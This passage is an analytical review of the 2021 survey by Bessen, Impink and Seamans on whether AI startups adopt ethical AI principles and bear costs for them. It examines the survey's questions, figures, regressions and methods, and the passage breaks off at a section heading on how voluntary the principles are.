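# "The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups": the 2022 survey by Bessen, Impink and Seamans

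## What the survey asked, and whom

In early 2021 Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed startups around the world that build artificial intelligence. They asked whether each firm had a set of ethical AI principles, and whether it had ever lost a customer, an employee or some of its training data (the examples from which an AI system learns) because of those principles. In *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), they reported that 58% of the startups had principles, while only a minority reported each kind of loss. No law obliged these firms to adopt principles, so the survey is evidence about self-regulation, meaning rules that firms set and enforce for themselves.

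James Bessen is an economist at the Technology & Policy Research Initiative (TPRI), part of Boston University's law school. Robert Seamans and Stephen Michael Impink were both at New York University's Stern School of Business when they ran the survey, and Impink later moved to HEC Paris. They added the ethics questions to a series of surveys that had started for other reasons. In a May 2018 note, *Proposal for Paper on Startups’ Use of Data for Artificial Intelligence*, Bessen and Seamans pointed out that nobody had surveyed firms about how they collected data to train AI or what they expected their AI to do to workers. The first round closed that September with 179 completed responses. Much of it was about jobs, and in *The Business of AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2018) concluded that the startups' products more often enhanced what people could do than replaced them. They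 turned next to privacy law. In *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2020) found that startups with European customers were more likely to create a position or reallocate resources because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. TPRI counted the 2021 round as its third annual survey, and the series had reached a sixth by 2024.

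### Why principles can be expensive for a young firm

The team's work on data explains why they expected ethics to be costly for startups. Large technology companies collect data from the users of their platforms. Startups have no such platforms, and without data they struggle to launch a product or raise money. In *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021) used earlier survey responses to show that startups with proprietary training data (data a firm can stop others from using) were more likely to win venture capital.

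If such a firm adopts principles that forbid training on personally identifiable information, or on records of ethnicity, gender or age, it has less data to train on, and its product may work worse. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) describe this case and two others in *Ethical AI development*, the working-paper version of the study. A startup that refuses to sell to the military or to certain police forces loses the revenue from those sales. One that dismisses a programmer may ship late, and a firm this young often survives by getting its product to market quickly.

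In the 2018 round, 80% of respondents trained their AI on their customers' data, so a startup that turns a customer away may lose training data as well as the sale.

Ethical principles might also bring benefits that offset their cost. Bessen and his co-authors thought they could reassure investors who fear a scandal, or large technology firms deciding whether to share data with a small partner. The theory doesn't settle whether the costs or the benefits are larger, which is a good reason to survey the firms.

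Large companies moved first, and by 2021 Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, SAP and Sony had all published AI principles or guidelines. Bessen and colleagues cite a 2019 count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide, 18 of them from governments and about a quarter from private firms in the United States, Britain and the EU. In June 2020 Microsoft, following Amazon and IBM, said it would not sell facial recognition to the police. Bessen and colleagues judged that governments had done much less. In their view, the GDPR and California's consumer privacy law were the only wide-scale regulations that touched AI ethics, and both covered only privacy. Each firm decided for itself how to handle bias in an algorithm or unfair outcomes for one group of people.

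### Who answered

The researchers tested the questionnaire on several academics and people who work with startups, then ran it online from January to March 2021. They addressed it to founders, chief technical officers and other executives who would know both the business and the technology. Most of the names came from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies. The team selected firms there that had the keyword "artificial intelligence", had received funding, were still operating and had not gone public. Two smaller lists came from the Creative Destruction Lab, a startup incubator in Toronto, and from two other researchers, Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel.

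Bessen, Impink and Seamans contacted 3,790 startups and received responses from 225 that confirmed they develop AI products, a response rate of 6%. In the first round, 8.3% of the Crunchbase firms had responded.

Most of the tables in the working paper cover an even smaller group of 160 firms, about 4% of those contacted, because the team wanted to match each firm's answers with its age, size and funding in Crunchbase or a similar database, PitchBook. In the text, Bessen and colleagues put the number of firms with usable records at 151, and they do not reconcile the two figures. The headline 58% is 93 of the 160 firms.

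Because so few firms answered, the main worry is non-response bias, the error that arises when firms that answer a survey differ from those that do not. Founders who have drawn up principles may be more willing to answer a survey about them than founders who have never considered the matter, in which case 58% is too high for AI startups as a whole. Bessen, Impink and Seamans apply a statistical correction based on a firm's age and location, but they concede that it cannot account for differences they did not measure, and attitude to ethics is the obvious one.

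The ethics questions are numbered 50 to 52 in the questionnaire, well after those on data and privacy law. If respondents saw the questions in numerical order, they were far into a general business survey before they reached ethics, so interest in the subject was less likely to affect who took part.

The firms that answered were small and young, averaging 36 employees and just under four years of age. The lowest headcount in the working paper's summary table is 10, which suggests that the team worked from size bands, so 36 is a rough figure. The authors write that almost half of the firms had fewer than eleven employees, but their table shows 51 firms, or 32%. Perhaps the first figure describes all 225 respondents and the second the 160, though the authors do not say so.

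Almost 80% of responses came from the United States, Canada and Europe. The summary table has 66 American firms, only 11 of them from California, compared with 16 from Asia and 8 from the Middle East and Africa. This series has very little data on China. According to the 2018 paper, Crunchbase covers few Chinese startups, and in their 2021 paper on data Bessen and colleagues treated firms in China as unreachable. The results describe the state of Western startups, most with some outside funding, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

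### The questions

Everything the study reports about ethics comes from a few short questions. The table paraphrases each question and gives the term for what it measures.

| Term | Question to the startup |
|---|---|
| Ethical AI principles | Does your firm have a set of ethical AI principles? |
| Costly action | If it has principles, has it ever turned down business that conflicted with them, dismissed an employee who did not follow them, or stopped using training data that did not fit them? |
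| Pro-ethics action | Has it offered unconscious bias training, hired a female or under-represented minority programmer, considered gender or racial diversity in choosing training data, or sought expert advice on ethical issues? |
| Data-sharing relationship | Does it collaborate with other technology firms to access data? |
| GDPR experience | Has it created a post to handle GDPR compliance, moved resources to it, or deleted data to comply? |

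Respondents could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and most items also offered "not applicable". For principles, Bessen and colleagues code a yes as 1 and any other answer as 0, so a startup whose executive did not know whether it had principles is counted as having none. A startup that answered yes on principles is counted as an adopter. A startup that answered yes to at least one of the three GDPR questions is counted as having GDPR experience.

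The survey question lets respondents decide what counts as ethical AI principles, so the term covers any set of rules a firm says it follows in building and selling AI. A firm could answer yes if it had a ten-page code and a review board, or just a paragraph on its website. Bessen, Impink and Seamans sometimes write of "codified" principles, but their question does not mention writing anything down. They acknowledge that principles may mean very different things from one firm or industry to the next.

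The questions on costly actions ask whether something has ever happened, not how often it happened or how much money it cost. A startup that once declined a small contract therefore gives the same answer as one that gave up half its revenue. The study can count the firms that report each kind of costly action, but it doesn't estimate how much money ethical AI development costs a startup or how many months of delay it causes, although the conference paper's title could lead readers to expect such an estimate.

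These questions also apply only to firms with principles. Many founders whose firms have none might also refuse a customer they find distasteful or drop a dataset that makes them uneasy, but the survey would not record it. It is therefore hard to tell how much the principles themselves change what a firm does.

The questions about pro-ethics actions have the opposite limitation. The researchers asked them of every firm without mentioning principles, so both adopters and non-adopters could answer yes, but a yes may have little to do with ethics. For example, a startup that hired a woman because she was the best programmer to apply would count as having taken a pro-ethics action.

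The working paper describes its data-sharing measure as collaboration with a "high-technology firm", and often uses this to refer to very large companies, naming Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The survey question used the broader phrase "other technology firms", which could include other startups. The difference may be large. In *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, which used a later and larger sample, Impink (2024) reported that 48% of startups had a data-sharing relationship of any kind and 15% had one involving Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

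The 2021 survey asked startups directly, "Do you have ethical AI principles?" In the first round, Bessen and colleagues had avoided asking startups whether their technology put jobs at risk, because respondents might shade their answers to protect the industry's reputation. They asked instead which occupations gained and lost jobs at the startups' customers. The question about principles is open to the same objection, since few executives would want to answer no. The items on costly actions are somewhat safer because they concern particular events, and inventing a dismissal takes more nerve than claiming a set of values.

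### From web summary to conference paper

TPRI posted a short summary of the results, *Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021), on 5 August 2021. Lydia Reichensperger, a colleague at TPRI, was a fourth author. The summary already gave the 58% figure, but its shares for the three costly actions differ from those in the later working paper. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published that working paper in March 2022, with regression tables and the text of the questions.

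The last version appears on pages 92 to 106 of the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), an academic meeting of computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. AIES's *Schedule, Monday August 1st, 2022* (2022) lists it among the afternoon's lightning talks.

Between March and August, the authors added the word "cost" to the title and changed some of the claims in the abstract. The March abstract lists funding from institutional investors, beyond the seed stage, among the things that make a startup more likely to have principles. This does not fit well with the working paper's own regressions, where such funding, taken by itself, is associated with fewer adopters. The AIES abstract omits the claim and instead reports that startups with principles are more likely to take all four pro-ethics actions. The working paper has no table comparing adopters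 with other firms on those actions, so this claim seems to rest on analysis the authors added for the conference.

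## Having principles and acting on them at a cost

The table separates the answers of the 160 firms in the working paper by Bessen and colleagues on having ethical principles, bearing a cost for them, and taking steps such as seeking advice on ethics or more diverse data. A startup can have principles that have never cost it anything, or take such steps without having principles. The costly action firms reported most often was turning down business.

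| Answer | Firms | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ethical AI principles | 93 | 58% | |
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 6% | 11% |
| Hired a minority or female programmer | 110 | 69% | not given |
| Considered diversity in choosing data | 74 | 46% | not given |
| Sought expert advice on ethics | 56 | 35% | not given |
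| Offered unconscious bias training | 43 | 27% | not given |

The working paper gives the costly actions only as shares of all 160 firms (it reports 7% for dismissals, although 10 out of 160 is closer to 6%). These shares understate adopters' willingness to make sacrifices for their principles, because they include 67 firms to which the question did not apply. The last column leaves those firms out, which raises the share that turned down business from 23% to 40%.

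This assumes that firms without principles skipped the question or answered no. The correlations in the paper's appendix suggest that nearly all did. A correlation measures how closely two answers go together, and runs from −1 to 1. If every firm that reported a costly action had principles, then having principles should correlate at about 0.47 with turning down business, 0.43 with dropping data and 0.22 with dismissing someone. Bessen and colleagues report 0.46, 0.43 and 0.23.

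They also write that more than half of adopters reported at least one costly action, without giving the number, but it can be estimated from the same appendix. The three actions drew 80 yes answers, many from the same firms. About 20 startups had both dropped data and turned down business, and about nine of the ten that had dismissed an employee had also turned down business. Subtracting these overlaps leaves roughly 50 firms with at least one costly action, which is 54% of adopters and a little under a third of the whole sample.

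### Conflicting figures for dismissals

In their 2021 summary, Bessen and colleagues state that 30% of startups with principles had dismissed an employee because of them, 28% had dropped training data and only 9% had turned down business. A chart in the working paper has the same percentages and labels. The 30% figure for dismissals is almost certainly a mistake, though it would be the most surprising result in the study if it were correct.

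The chart compares startups that have more than ten employees with smaller ones, and the printed percentages seem to be for the larger group. 30% of that group's 109 firms would be 33 dismissals, but the table in the same paper shows only 10 in the entire sample. Even if the chart covers only adopters, 30% of the about 67 larger adopters would be 20 dismissals, still twice the table's total.

The numbers fit if the labels for dismissals and lost business were switched by mistake. Nine per cent of 109 is 10 dismissals, and 30% is 33 firms that turned down business, out of 37 in the table. A second chart, which splits the answers by region, shows 34% for lost business, 25% for dropped data and 5% for dismissals, the same order as in the table.

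The apparent swap also affects the working paper's text, where Bessen and colleagues write that larger startups are much more likely to dismiss an employee. With the labels corrected, the sentence should be about turning down business, but I would not rely on that version either.

It would mean that only four of the 51 smaller firms had ever turned business away, but the paper's regressions show almost no difference by size. The counts in the table are safer to cite. The 2021 summary also seems to present percentages for larger firms as if they described all adopters.

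### Steps that need no principles

Pro-ethics actions were more common than costly ones. At least 17 firms had hired a minority or female programmer without having principles, since 110 had made such a hire and only 93 had principles. The figures changed little in the larger sample of 376 responses that Impink presented in 2024. In that sample, 59% had principles, 62% had made such a hire, 45% had considered diversity in their data, 36% had sought advice and 24% had offered bias training. Almost 80% of startups had taken at least one pro-ethics action, according to *Start-ups and AI ethics*, an account of the team's follow-up research by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The samples may overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

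Hiring, the most common of the four actions, also depends on firm size. Startups with more than ten employees were more likely to report it, and a firm that hires more programmers is more likely to hire at least one who is a woman or from a minority. Bias training and expert advice are harder to do by accident, and only about a quarter of firms reported the training and about a third the advice.

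American startups were more likely than European ones to look for diverse training data and to offer bias training, while European startups were more likely to turn down business or drop data. The groups are small enough that these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Where principles are more common

About 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. Both figures are above the overall 58%, which is impossible if all three cover the same firms. The size comparison probably leaves out firms that answered "I don't know". Elsewhere in the working paper, Bessen and colleagues mention 58 firms without principles. Adding the 93 with principles makes 151, nine short of the full sample. If those nine didn't know or didn't answer, excluding them raises the overall share with principles to 62%, which falls between the figures for the two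 size groups.

The share of firms with principles was 71% in Asia, 61% in North America, 58% in Europe and 50% in the Middle East and Africa. The figures for Asia and for the Middle East and Africa are based on so few firms that one founder's answer could change the first by six percentage points and the second by more than twelve.

More than 40% of adopters sold to customers in finance and healthcare, and fewer than 20% sold to governments, schools, farms or law enforcement. These percentages don't show whether a startup that sells to hospitals is more likely to have principles than one that sells to farms, because healthcare may attract more startups of every kind. A chart in the appendix compares industries more directly, and shows that the share of firms with principles ranges from 52% to 91% depending on the customers' industry. Bessen and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity of the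 data matters, since a startup working with patient records has more to worry about than one working with soil and rainfall measurements.

Startups with principles were also more likely to protect their data by technical means. About 60% of startups that relied on contracts or passwords had principles, compared with 68% of those that removed identifying details from their data or logged who had access to it. This is modest evidence that principles are associated with different practices, even at firms that have never turned a customer away. But customers may demand both principles and stronger protection from firms that handle medical or financial data.

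Startups with AI principles were more likely than those without to use every type of algorithm in the survey except neural networks. Of the 58 startups without principles, 45 (78%) used neural networks, which usually need large amounts of training data. Firms without principles were also more likely to call data the most important resource in their market. Bessen and colleagues think that startups that depend heavily on data may care more about getting it than about ethics. That is plausible, but the type of product could also explain the pattern. A startup that recognises crop diseases in photographs would probably use a neural network, and it might have no personal data to write principles about. Most of the startups that used neural networks still had principles.

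### Principles that have never cost anything

Somewhat more than 40 adopters reported no costly action. Some of them probably had principles only for show. Others may never have met a situation in which their principles applied, a possibility that the 2021 summary by Bessen and colleagues allows for. Many of these young firms would have had few customers to refuse or employees to dismiss.

Principles can also change what a firm does before any conflict arises, perhaps at considerable expense, without the survey counting a costly action. Bessen, Impink and Seamans asked whether a firm had *stopped* using certain training data, so a startup that decided at the outset never to collect data on ethnicity would answer no. Similarly, a company that announces it will not sell to the military may never receive an order from the military to turn down.

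The answers in this survey don't distinguish a startup that faced five conflicts and gave way in all of them from one that faced none. To separate empty principles from untested ones, the researchers would need to ask how often a conflict had come up and what the firm did each time.

Gilbert + Tobin report a similar figure from the follow-up research, in which 40% had never invoked their policy in a way that led to a costly outcome. *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024), which reports on the sixth round of the survey, still lists among its research questions whether principles lead startups to turn down business, or to set up audits and oversight boards.

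### What counts as a cost

Answering yes to one of the costly actions doesn't clearly prove that a firm's principles had a cost either. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that the same thing might have happened without the principles, or that respondents might have wrongly blamed the principles. A programmer fired for ignoring the firm's data rules may also have been bad at the job. A founder who turned down a difficult customer with a small budget may remember the decision as a matter of principle.

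Interviews show more clearly what such decisions look like. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI startups. One said the team had refused client requests it was not comfortable with, and that the company was looking for investors who were not afraid to lose some sales for the sake of shared values. The survey question was meant to capture this kind of event. Unlike the survey, the interview includes the motive, but neither gives the amount of money involved.

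The survey also leaves out most of the routine expense of ethical development. In *What Is the Cost of AI Ethics?*, Kemell and Vakkuri (2024) adapted a framework from research on software quality to divide the subject into ethics investment, ethics maintenance and ethics revenues. Investment is what a firm spends to get started, for example on training, new tools and recruiting experts. Maintenance covers recurring expenses such as meetings, extra documentation and the experts' salaries. Revenues are what the firm gains from higher sales, a better reputation or avoided failures.

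Kemell and Vakkuri applied this to three software projects in which ethics was a key requirement. In one, a team of four built a tool for making predictions in education. The project began with a one-hour meeting to decide on including ethics, a training workshop of an hour and a half, and a kickoff meeting of two and a half hours. Thirteen people attended the workshop and five the kickoff, so those two sessions took 32 person-hours. The project then included a one-hour meeting with an ethics expert every week and one or two pages of documentation for each round of development. Kemell and Vakkuri could not quantify the hours developers spent applying the ethics method in their daily work, which may well have taken the most time.

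None of this would count as a costly action in the startup survey. Two of the pro-ethics actions, expert advice and bias training, are investments in Kemell and Vakkuri's sense, but the survey records only whether they happened. The team's own work also doesn't always separate pro-ethics actions from costly ones. Impink's 2024 slides list dropping data and turning down business as pro-ethics actions, alongside hiring minority programmers.

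The software-quality framework also suggests a less flattering reading of some costly actions, because it separates the cost of preventing defects from the cost of fixing them later. A startup that stops using a dataset after building a product on it is paying for a fix that more careful planning might have avoided. If so, a firm that reports dropping data may have started thinking about ethics later than one that reports nothing, and is not necessarily more ethical.

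Neither study measures the revenue that ethical principles might bring in. The survey had no question about whether principles had ever won a startup a customer, so it cannot give a net cost, and Kemell and Vakkuri's projects were trial versions that had not yet earned anything. One of their cases does hint at how much customers value ethics. A design agency had specifically asked for ethical software but came to see the ethics work as a secondary priority, and it was among the things the team cut to save money near the end of the project.

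One entrepreneur told Winecoff and Watkins that he had included diverse training data so that his models would work for a wider range of cases. Competitors who tested on more uniform data could advertise higher accuracy, and his company lost credibility in direct comparisons. In the startup survey, his firm could report that it had considered diversity when choosing its data, but no question would let it report the damage to its reputation.

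## Which startups adopt principles and which bear costs

Startups that worked with other technology firms to get data were more likely to have ethical AI principles, and more likely to have given something up for them. Startups that had taken steps to comply with the GDPR were also more likely to have principles. Bessen and colleagues measured these differences with regressions that held some of the firms' other characteristics constant.

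Every outcome in these regressions is a yes or a no, coded as 1 or 0, so a coefficient of 0.23 means the share of firms that said yes is 23 percentage points higher. The researchers control for whether a firm has fewer than eleven employees and whether its headquarters are in San Francisco, London, New York, Boston or Hong Kong, where venture capital firms cluster. They also adjust for non-response and weight the firms.

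The table gives the differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance between samples of firms. The true difference is probably within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Answer | Firms with a data-sharing relationship, compared with others | Firms with GDPR experience, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
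| Has ethical AI principles | +23 (8) | +24 (8) |
| Turned down business | +23 (6) | +8 (6) |
| Stopped using some training data | +15 (6) | +18 (6) |
| Dismissed an employee | +10 (4) | +5 (4) |
| Considered diversity in choosing data | +19 (8) | +12 (8) |
| Offered unconscious bias training | +5 (7) | +14 (7) |

In the sample, 45% of firms had a data-sharing relationship and 63% had GDPR experience. Based on these shares, an estimated 71% of startups with a data-sharing relationship had principles, compared with about 48% of those without one. The estimates are about 67% for startups with GDPR experience and 43% for those without it. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to estimate their size precisely. For data sharing, the responses are consistent with a difference of anywhere from 7 to 39 percentage points.

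These models explain only about 3% of the variation in adoption. Having a data partner poorly predicts whether a particular startup has principles. Nearly three in ten startups with a partner had no principles, while almost half of those without a partner had them.

The dismissal figure is the most fragile because only ten firms had dismissed anyone, and about eight of them had a data-sharing relationship. If two of those eight had answered the data question differently, the gap would shrink from roughly nine points to four.

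One executive answered all the questions for each firm, so a respondent who tended to answer "yes" throughout could create links between unrelated answers. The correlation of only 0.07 between data sharing and GDPR experience is some evidence against this, since that habit would have raised it. The low correlation also makes it unlikely that one of the two is just a proxy for the other.

A chart in the working paper's appendix seems to show that 55% of the startups that collaborate with technology firms for data have ethical AI principles. That is below the overall rate of 58% and well below the 71% that the regression implies. The discrepancy is harder to explain, but the chart's scale runs to 180 respondents, so it may cover a larger group than the 160 firms in the regressions.

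### How much of the cost comes from adoption alone

The regressions on costly actions include the 67 firms that had no principles and so could hardly have lost business because of them. A group with more adopters will therefore report more costly actions even if its adopters are no more willing to make sacrifices than those in other groups.

If all adopters had turned down business at the same rate, 40%, whether or not they had a data partner, data-sharing startups would still be about 9 points more likely to have turned down business, because they are 22.9 points more likely to be adopters (0.229 × 0.40). That accounts for 9 of the 23 points in the table. The other 14 would have to come from a difference between adopters with a data partner and adopters without one.

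In a rough check based on the published figures, about 51 adopters had a data-sharing relationship and 42 did not. About 26 of the 51 (half) had turned down business, compared with 11 of the 42 (a quarter). A gap that wide would be unusual if data sharing made no difference among adopters.

The same calculation gives a weaker result for training data. Higher adoption alone would produce about 8 of the 15 points. Among adopters, an estimated 41% of startups with a data partner had dropped data, compared with an estimated 29% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. For GDPR experience, higher adoption alone would produce about 8 of the 18 points. Bessen and colleagues could have settled this by running the regressions on the 93 adopters alone, but they do not report doing so.

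### Who the data partners are

Bessen and colleagues interpret the data-sharing result as a sign that large technology companies set the norms that startups follow. In their 2021 summary, they wrote that startups that had a relationship with firms like Amazon, Google or Microsoft were more likely to establish principles. HEC Paris' *Rethinking AI Ethics Beyond Compliance* (2025), where Impink describes the finding, names the same three companies.

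However, the survey question covered technology firms of any size, and in Impink's later sample more than two-thirds of the startups with a data partner had none of those three as a partner. If the proportion was similar in 2021, only about 22 of the 72 data-sharing startups in the regressions partnered with any of the three. The result could describe those 22 firms or startups that trade data with each other.

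According to Gilbert + Tobin, the team later added data on startups' cloud providers and found that startups with a relationship with a major technology firm were more likely to have an ethics policy. Region, size, prior funding and whether a founder had an MBA made little difference to the estimate. This finding supports the claim about large firms better than the 2021 question does, although a relationship with a cloud provider does not necessarily involve sharing data.

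### Why partners and principles might go together

Bessen and colleagues offer two explanations. Startups may adopt principles to satisfy a technology firm that prefers to share data with startups that have them, because the firm could be liable or embarrassed if a partner misused the data. Or startups may adopt principles because they have learned the firm's ideas about ethics through startup accelerators, marketing programmes and cloud services.

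The influence could also run the other way, with principles helping a startup win partners. Bessen, Impink and Seamans say they cannot rule this out. They surveyed each firm once and did not ask when it adopted its principles or began sharing data, so they cannot tell which came first. Even a startup that wrote its principles first might have done so with a future partner in mind.

Data sharing may also make ethical choices easier. Gilbert + Tobin quote the researchers' later suggestion that startups without data-sharing relationships may not have enough data to drop the less representative part. A startup with a second source can discard a flawed dataset and still have a product. This would explain the result for dropping data, but it is a weaker explanation of why data-sharing startups turned down business more often. They may have had more customers, and so more occasions to refuse one.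 The regressions divide firms by size only at eleven employees, so a startup of 12 people is in the same category as one of 200.

Competition for staff is another possible cause. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and linked them to the firms' job postings, publications and patents. They argue that AI scientists favour responsible practices and that firms commit to principles to attract them. A startup that recruits well-known researchers may also find it easier to arrange a data partnership, so its hiring goals could explain both the partnership and the principles.

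Founders' plans for their company could have a similar effect. In *The Role of Complementary Technical Asset in Scaling*, a study of 669 AI startups, Impink (2026) found that sharing resources with large technology suppliers was associated with a startup's exit intentions and its access to funding. A founder who hopes to sell to a large technology firm has reason to seek a relationship with one early, and perhaps to adopt the principles a buyer would expect.

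The regressions on principles do not control for the kind of data a startup uses or the industry it sells to, although adoption varies widely by industry. A company that analyses hospital records may need both a data partner and a set of principles, even if the partner had no influence on its decision to adopt them. The researchers could have tested this explanation more easily than the others here, since they asked about customers' industries in the same survey.

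### What GDPR experience measures

Bessen and colleagues suggest that a startup that has dealt with privacy law may have learned how to handle complicated rules, which helps it adopt and follow principles. But deleting data to comply with the law also counts as GDPR experience, and this overlaps with one of the outcomes, dropping data. A startup might delete European customer records it had used for training, partly because of the law and partly because its principles forbid using personal data without consent. Its executive could then truthfully answer yes to both the GDPR question and the question about dropping data, so the same deletion would count as both GDPR experience and a costly action.

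The Regulatory Review reports that a majority of respondents to the team's earlier survey on the GDPR had deleted data. Reason Foundation's *GDPR and constraints for AI startups* puts the share at about three-quarters, compared with 70% that created a role and 63% that diverted resources. These figures suggest that many of the firms with GDPR experience had deleted data, but they do not transfer directly to the 2021 round, in which only 63% of firms reported any of these three actions.

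As one would expect from such an overlap, GDPR experience is clearly associated with dropping data, but its links with turning down business and dismissing employees are small enough to be due to chance. A real skill in following rules might produce the same pattern, since privacy law is mostly about data. The researchers could test which explanation is right by rebuilding the measure without the question on deletion and seeing how much of the 18 points remains.

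The overlap is less of a problem for the 24-point difference in having principles, because deleting data for legal reasons does not by itself give a firm a set of principles. However, GDPR experience may reflect other differences between firms. It may partly reflect having customers in Europe, which Bessen and colleagues linked to compliance work in 2020. Handling personal data may also matter, since a startup that handles none has little reason to create a position or move resources for the GDPR, and less reason to write ethical principles. Bessen, Impink and Seamans call the GDPR experience "prior", but the survey did not ask whether compliance came before the principles.

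### The contradictory results on funding

The working paper's regressions contradict the claim in its abstract that startups with institutional funding beyond the seed stage are more likely to have principles. When Bessen and colleagues considered this funding by itself, firms that had it were 25 points less likely to have principles (standard error 9). Funding of any kind before the end of 2019 made little difference (−6 points, standard error 9).

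The abstract's claim seems to come from a further model that includes both kinds of funding and an interaction between them. An interaction term measures how far firms with both characteristics depart from what one would get by adding up the two separate effects. The coefficients, all relative to firms with neither kind of funding, are:

- −0.47 for funding before the end of 2019
- −0.06 for institutional funding
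- +0.37 for the interaction, which applies only to firms with both

For a firm with both kinds of funding, the two negative effects and the positive interaction add up to −0.47 − 0.06 + 0.37, or about −0.17 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Such firms were therefore about 17 points less likely to have principles than firms with neither. The positive interaction only makes this gap smaller than the 53 points that the two negative effects would produce by themselves. Bessen and colleagues misread the interaction term when they write that firms with both had "relatively higher" adoption than other firms.

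The researchers also seem to have mixed up the funding variables. By the paper's definitions, a startup with institutional funding in the period must also have had funding before the end of 2019. Institutional funding and the interaction would then cover exactly the same firms, making it impossible to estimate their effects separately, yet the table reports both. The large negative coefficient also moves from institutional funding in the simpler model to general funding in this one, as if the labels had been swapped. The sum of −17 is the same either way.

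"The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups" reports in its text that 24% of firms had institutional funding, but its summary table gives 11% for institutional funding and 24% for seed funding. The regression finds a gap of 25 points with a standard error of 9, which is about the standard error expected if the funded group had 36 firms, or 24% of the sample in that model. With 11%, or about 17 firms, the standard error would be nearer 12. The result labelled as later-stage funding may therefore be about seed funding.

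In August 2021, Bessen and colleagues reported that prior funding did not appear to be related to having principles. The 2022 working paper is not good evidence that investment makes startups either more or less likely to adopt them.

### Correcting for firms that did not answer

The researchers use James Heckman's two-step method to address non-response. They first estimate how likely each startup was to answer the survey, given its characteristics. From that they calculate the inverse Mills ratio, φ(*wγ*)/Φ(*wγ*), where *w* is the firm's characteristics, *γ* is the weight each has in predicting a response, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The ratio is largest for the firms least likely to answer. They then add it to the main regression, which is meant to remove the bias that arises when unmeasured reasons for answering are related to the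 outcome.

The response model that Bessen and colleagues report uses only two facts about each firm, whether it was less than three years old and whether it was in California, so the correction term can take only four values. Californian startups were far less likely to respond. If a firm elsewhere had a 5% chance of responding, a comparable Californian firm would have a chance of under 1%. Being less than three years old would raise a 5% chance to about 7%. In the text, however, Bessen and colleagues write that younger firms were less likely to respond.

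Bessen, Impink and Seamans contacted 3,790 startups, but this model compares the respondents with the 4,956 then listed in the databases (the table gives 4,296 firms, and they do not explain the difference). The model therefore counts hundreds of firms that never received the survey as having declined to answer it.

The method works best with at least one characteristic that affects whether a firm responds but is not otherwise related to the outcome. *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, a study of how management researchers use the method, finds that they often lack a valid variable of this kind, which makes the method less reliable. Age is a doubtful choice here because it seems related to adoption. The working paper's appendix shows that 75% of firms without principles were young, compared with 56% of adopters. This means about 51% of young startups and 71% of older ones had principles, a difference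 almost as large as those in the main findings.

*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need an excluded variable but does need at least one characteristic measured on a continuous scale. Bessen, Impink and Seamans had each firm's age in years but reduced it to a yes-or-no variable.

Other conditions for a Heckman correction are also hard to meet with this survey. Certo, Busenbark and colleagues (2016), in *Sample selection bias and Heckman models in strategic management research*, emphasise the explanatory variable's own role in predicting who enters the sample. Bessen and his co-authors could not check this, because they knew about data sharing and GDPR experience only for the firms that answered. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of the method's use in criminology, lists common misapplications, including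 applying it to yes-or-no outcomes and using correction terms that overlap heavily with other variables in the regression.

Being in California and being in a venture capital city are likely to overlap here, because San Francisco counts as both. In their 2021 paper on data, Bessen and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.69 between being in San Francisco and being in California. For the ethics study, they say they checked that the variables in the two steps were not highly correlated, but the appendix table meant to show this repeats the previous table's numbers on hiring and bias training.

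The correction for non-response hardly changes the main results. Without it, and without any controls or weights, data-sharing startups are still 22.9 percentage points more likely to have principles, and those with GDPR experience are 24.3 points more likely. The findings therefore do not depend on the correction, whose method is questionable. Non-response could still bias them, however, because the correction does not account for founders' attitudes to ethics.

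### Matching on the outcome

The researchers also use coarsened exact matching to make two groups of firms comparable before comparing their results. They sort firms into broad categories by whether they are American, young and small. They then drop any firm whose category contains no firms from the other group, and weight the rest so that both groups have the same mix of categories.

Researchers normally match firms that have the characteristic whose effect they are studying with firms that lack it. In their 2021 paper, Bessen and colleagues matched startups that had proprietary data with startups that did not, then compared the venture capital each group raised. To study data sharing the same way, they would match startups that share data with startups that do not.

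In the ethics study, Bessen and colleagues match startups that have principles with startups that have none. Having principles is the outcome in the main regressions, so the matching does not make data-sharing startups similar to the others in age, size or location. This matching would suit a study of the effects of having principles, such as whether adopters raise more money.

Bessen, Impink and Seamans ran several other checks, including a probit model, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better, and two procedures that select control variables automatically. The estimates for adoption stayed close to the originals, at about 25 points for data sharing and between 23 and 26 for GDPR experience under automatic selection. These checks make it unlikely that the results come from one choice of model. But they all use the same answers from the same 160 firms, and they don't show whether a startup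 found its data partner before or after it wrote its principles.

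## What the survey says about industry self-regulation

Someone who opposes new AI laws could use the survey to argue that startups already regulate themselves:

1. Most AI startups adopt ethical principles, although no law requires them to.
2. More than half of those startups have given up customers, data or staff because of their principles.
3. A firm would not make such a sacrifice for principles it did not mean.
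4. Self-regulation therefore restrains what AI startups do.

Bessen and colleagues do not go that far. They asked about costly actions to find out whether firms follow their principles or just show them to investors. Their figures support the claims about adoption and sacrifice better than they support the conclusion, because the team recorded what executives said about their firms and did not examine the products.

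### How voluntary the principles are

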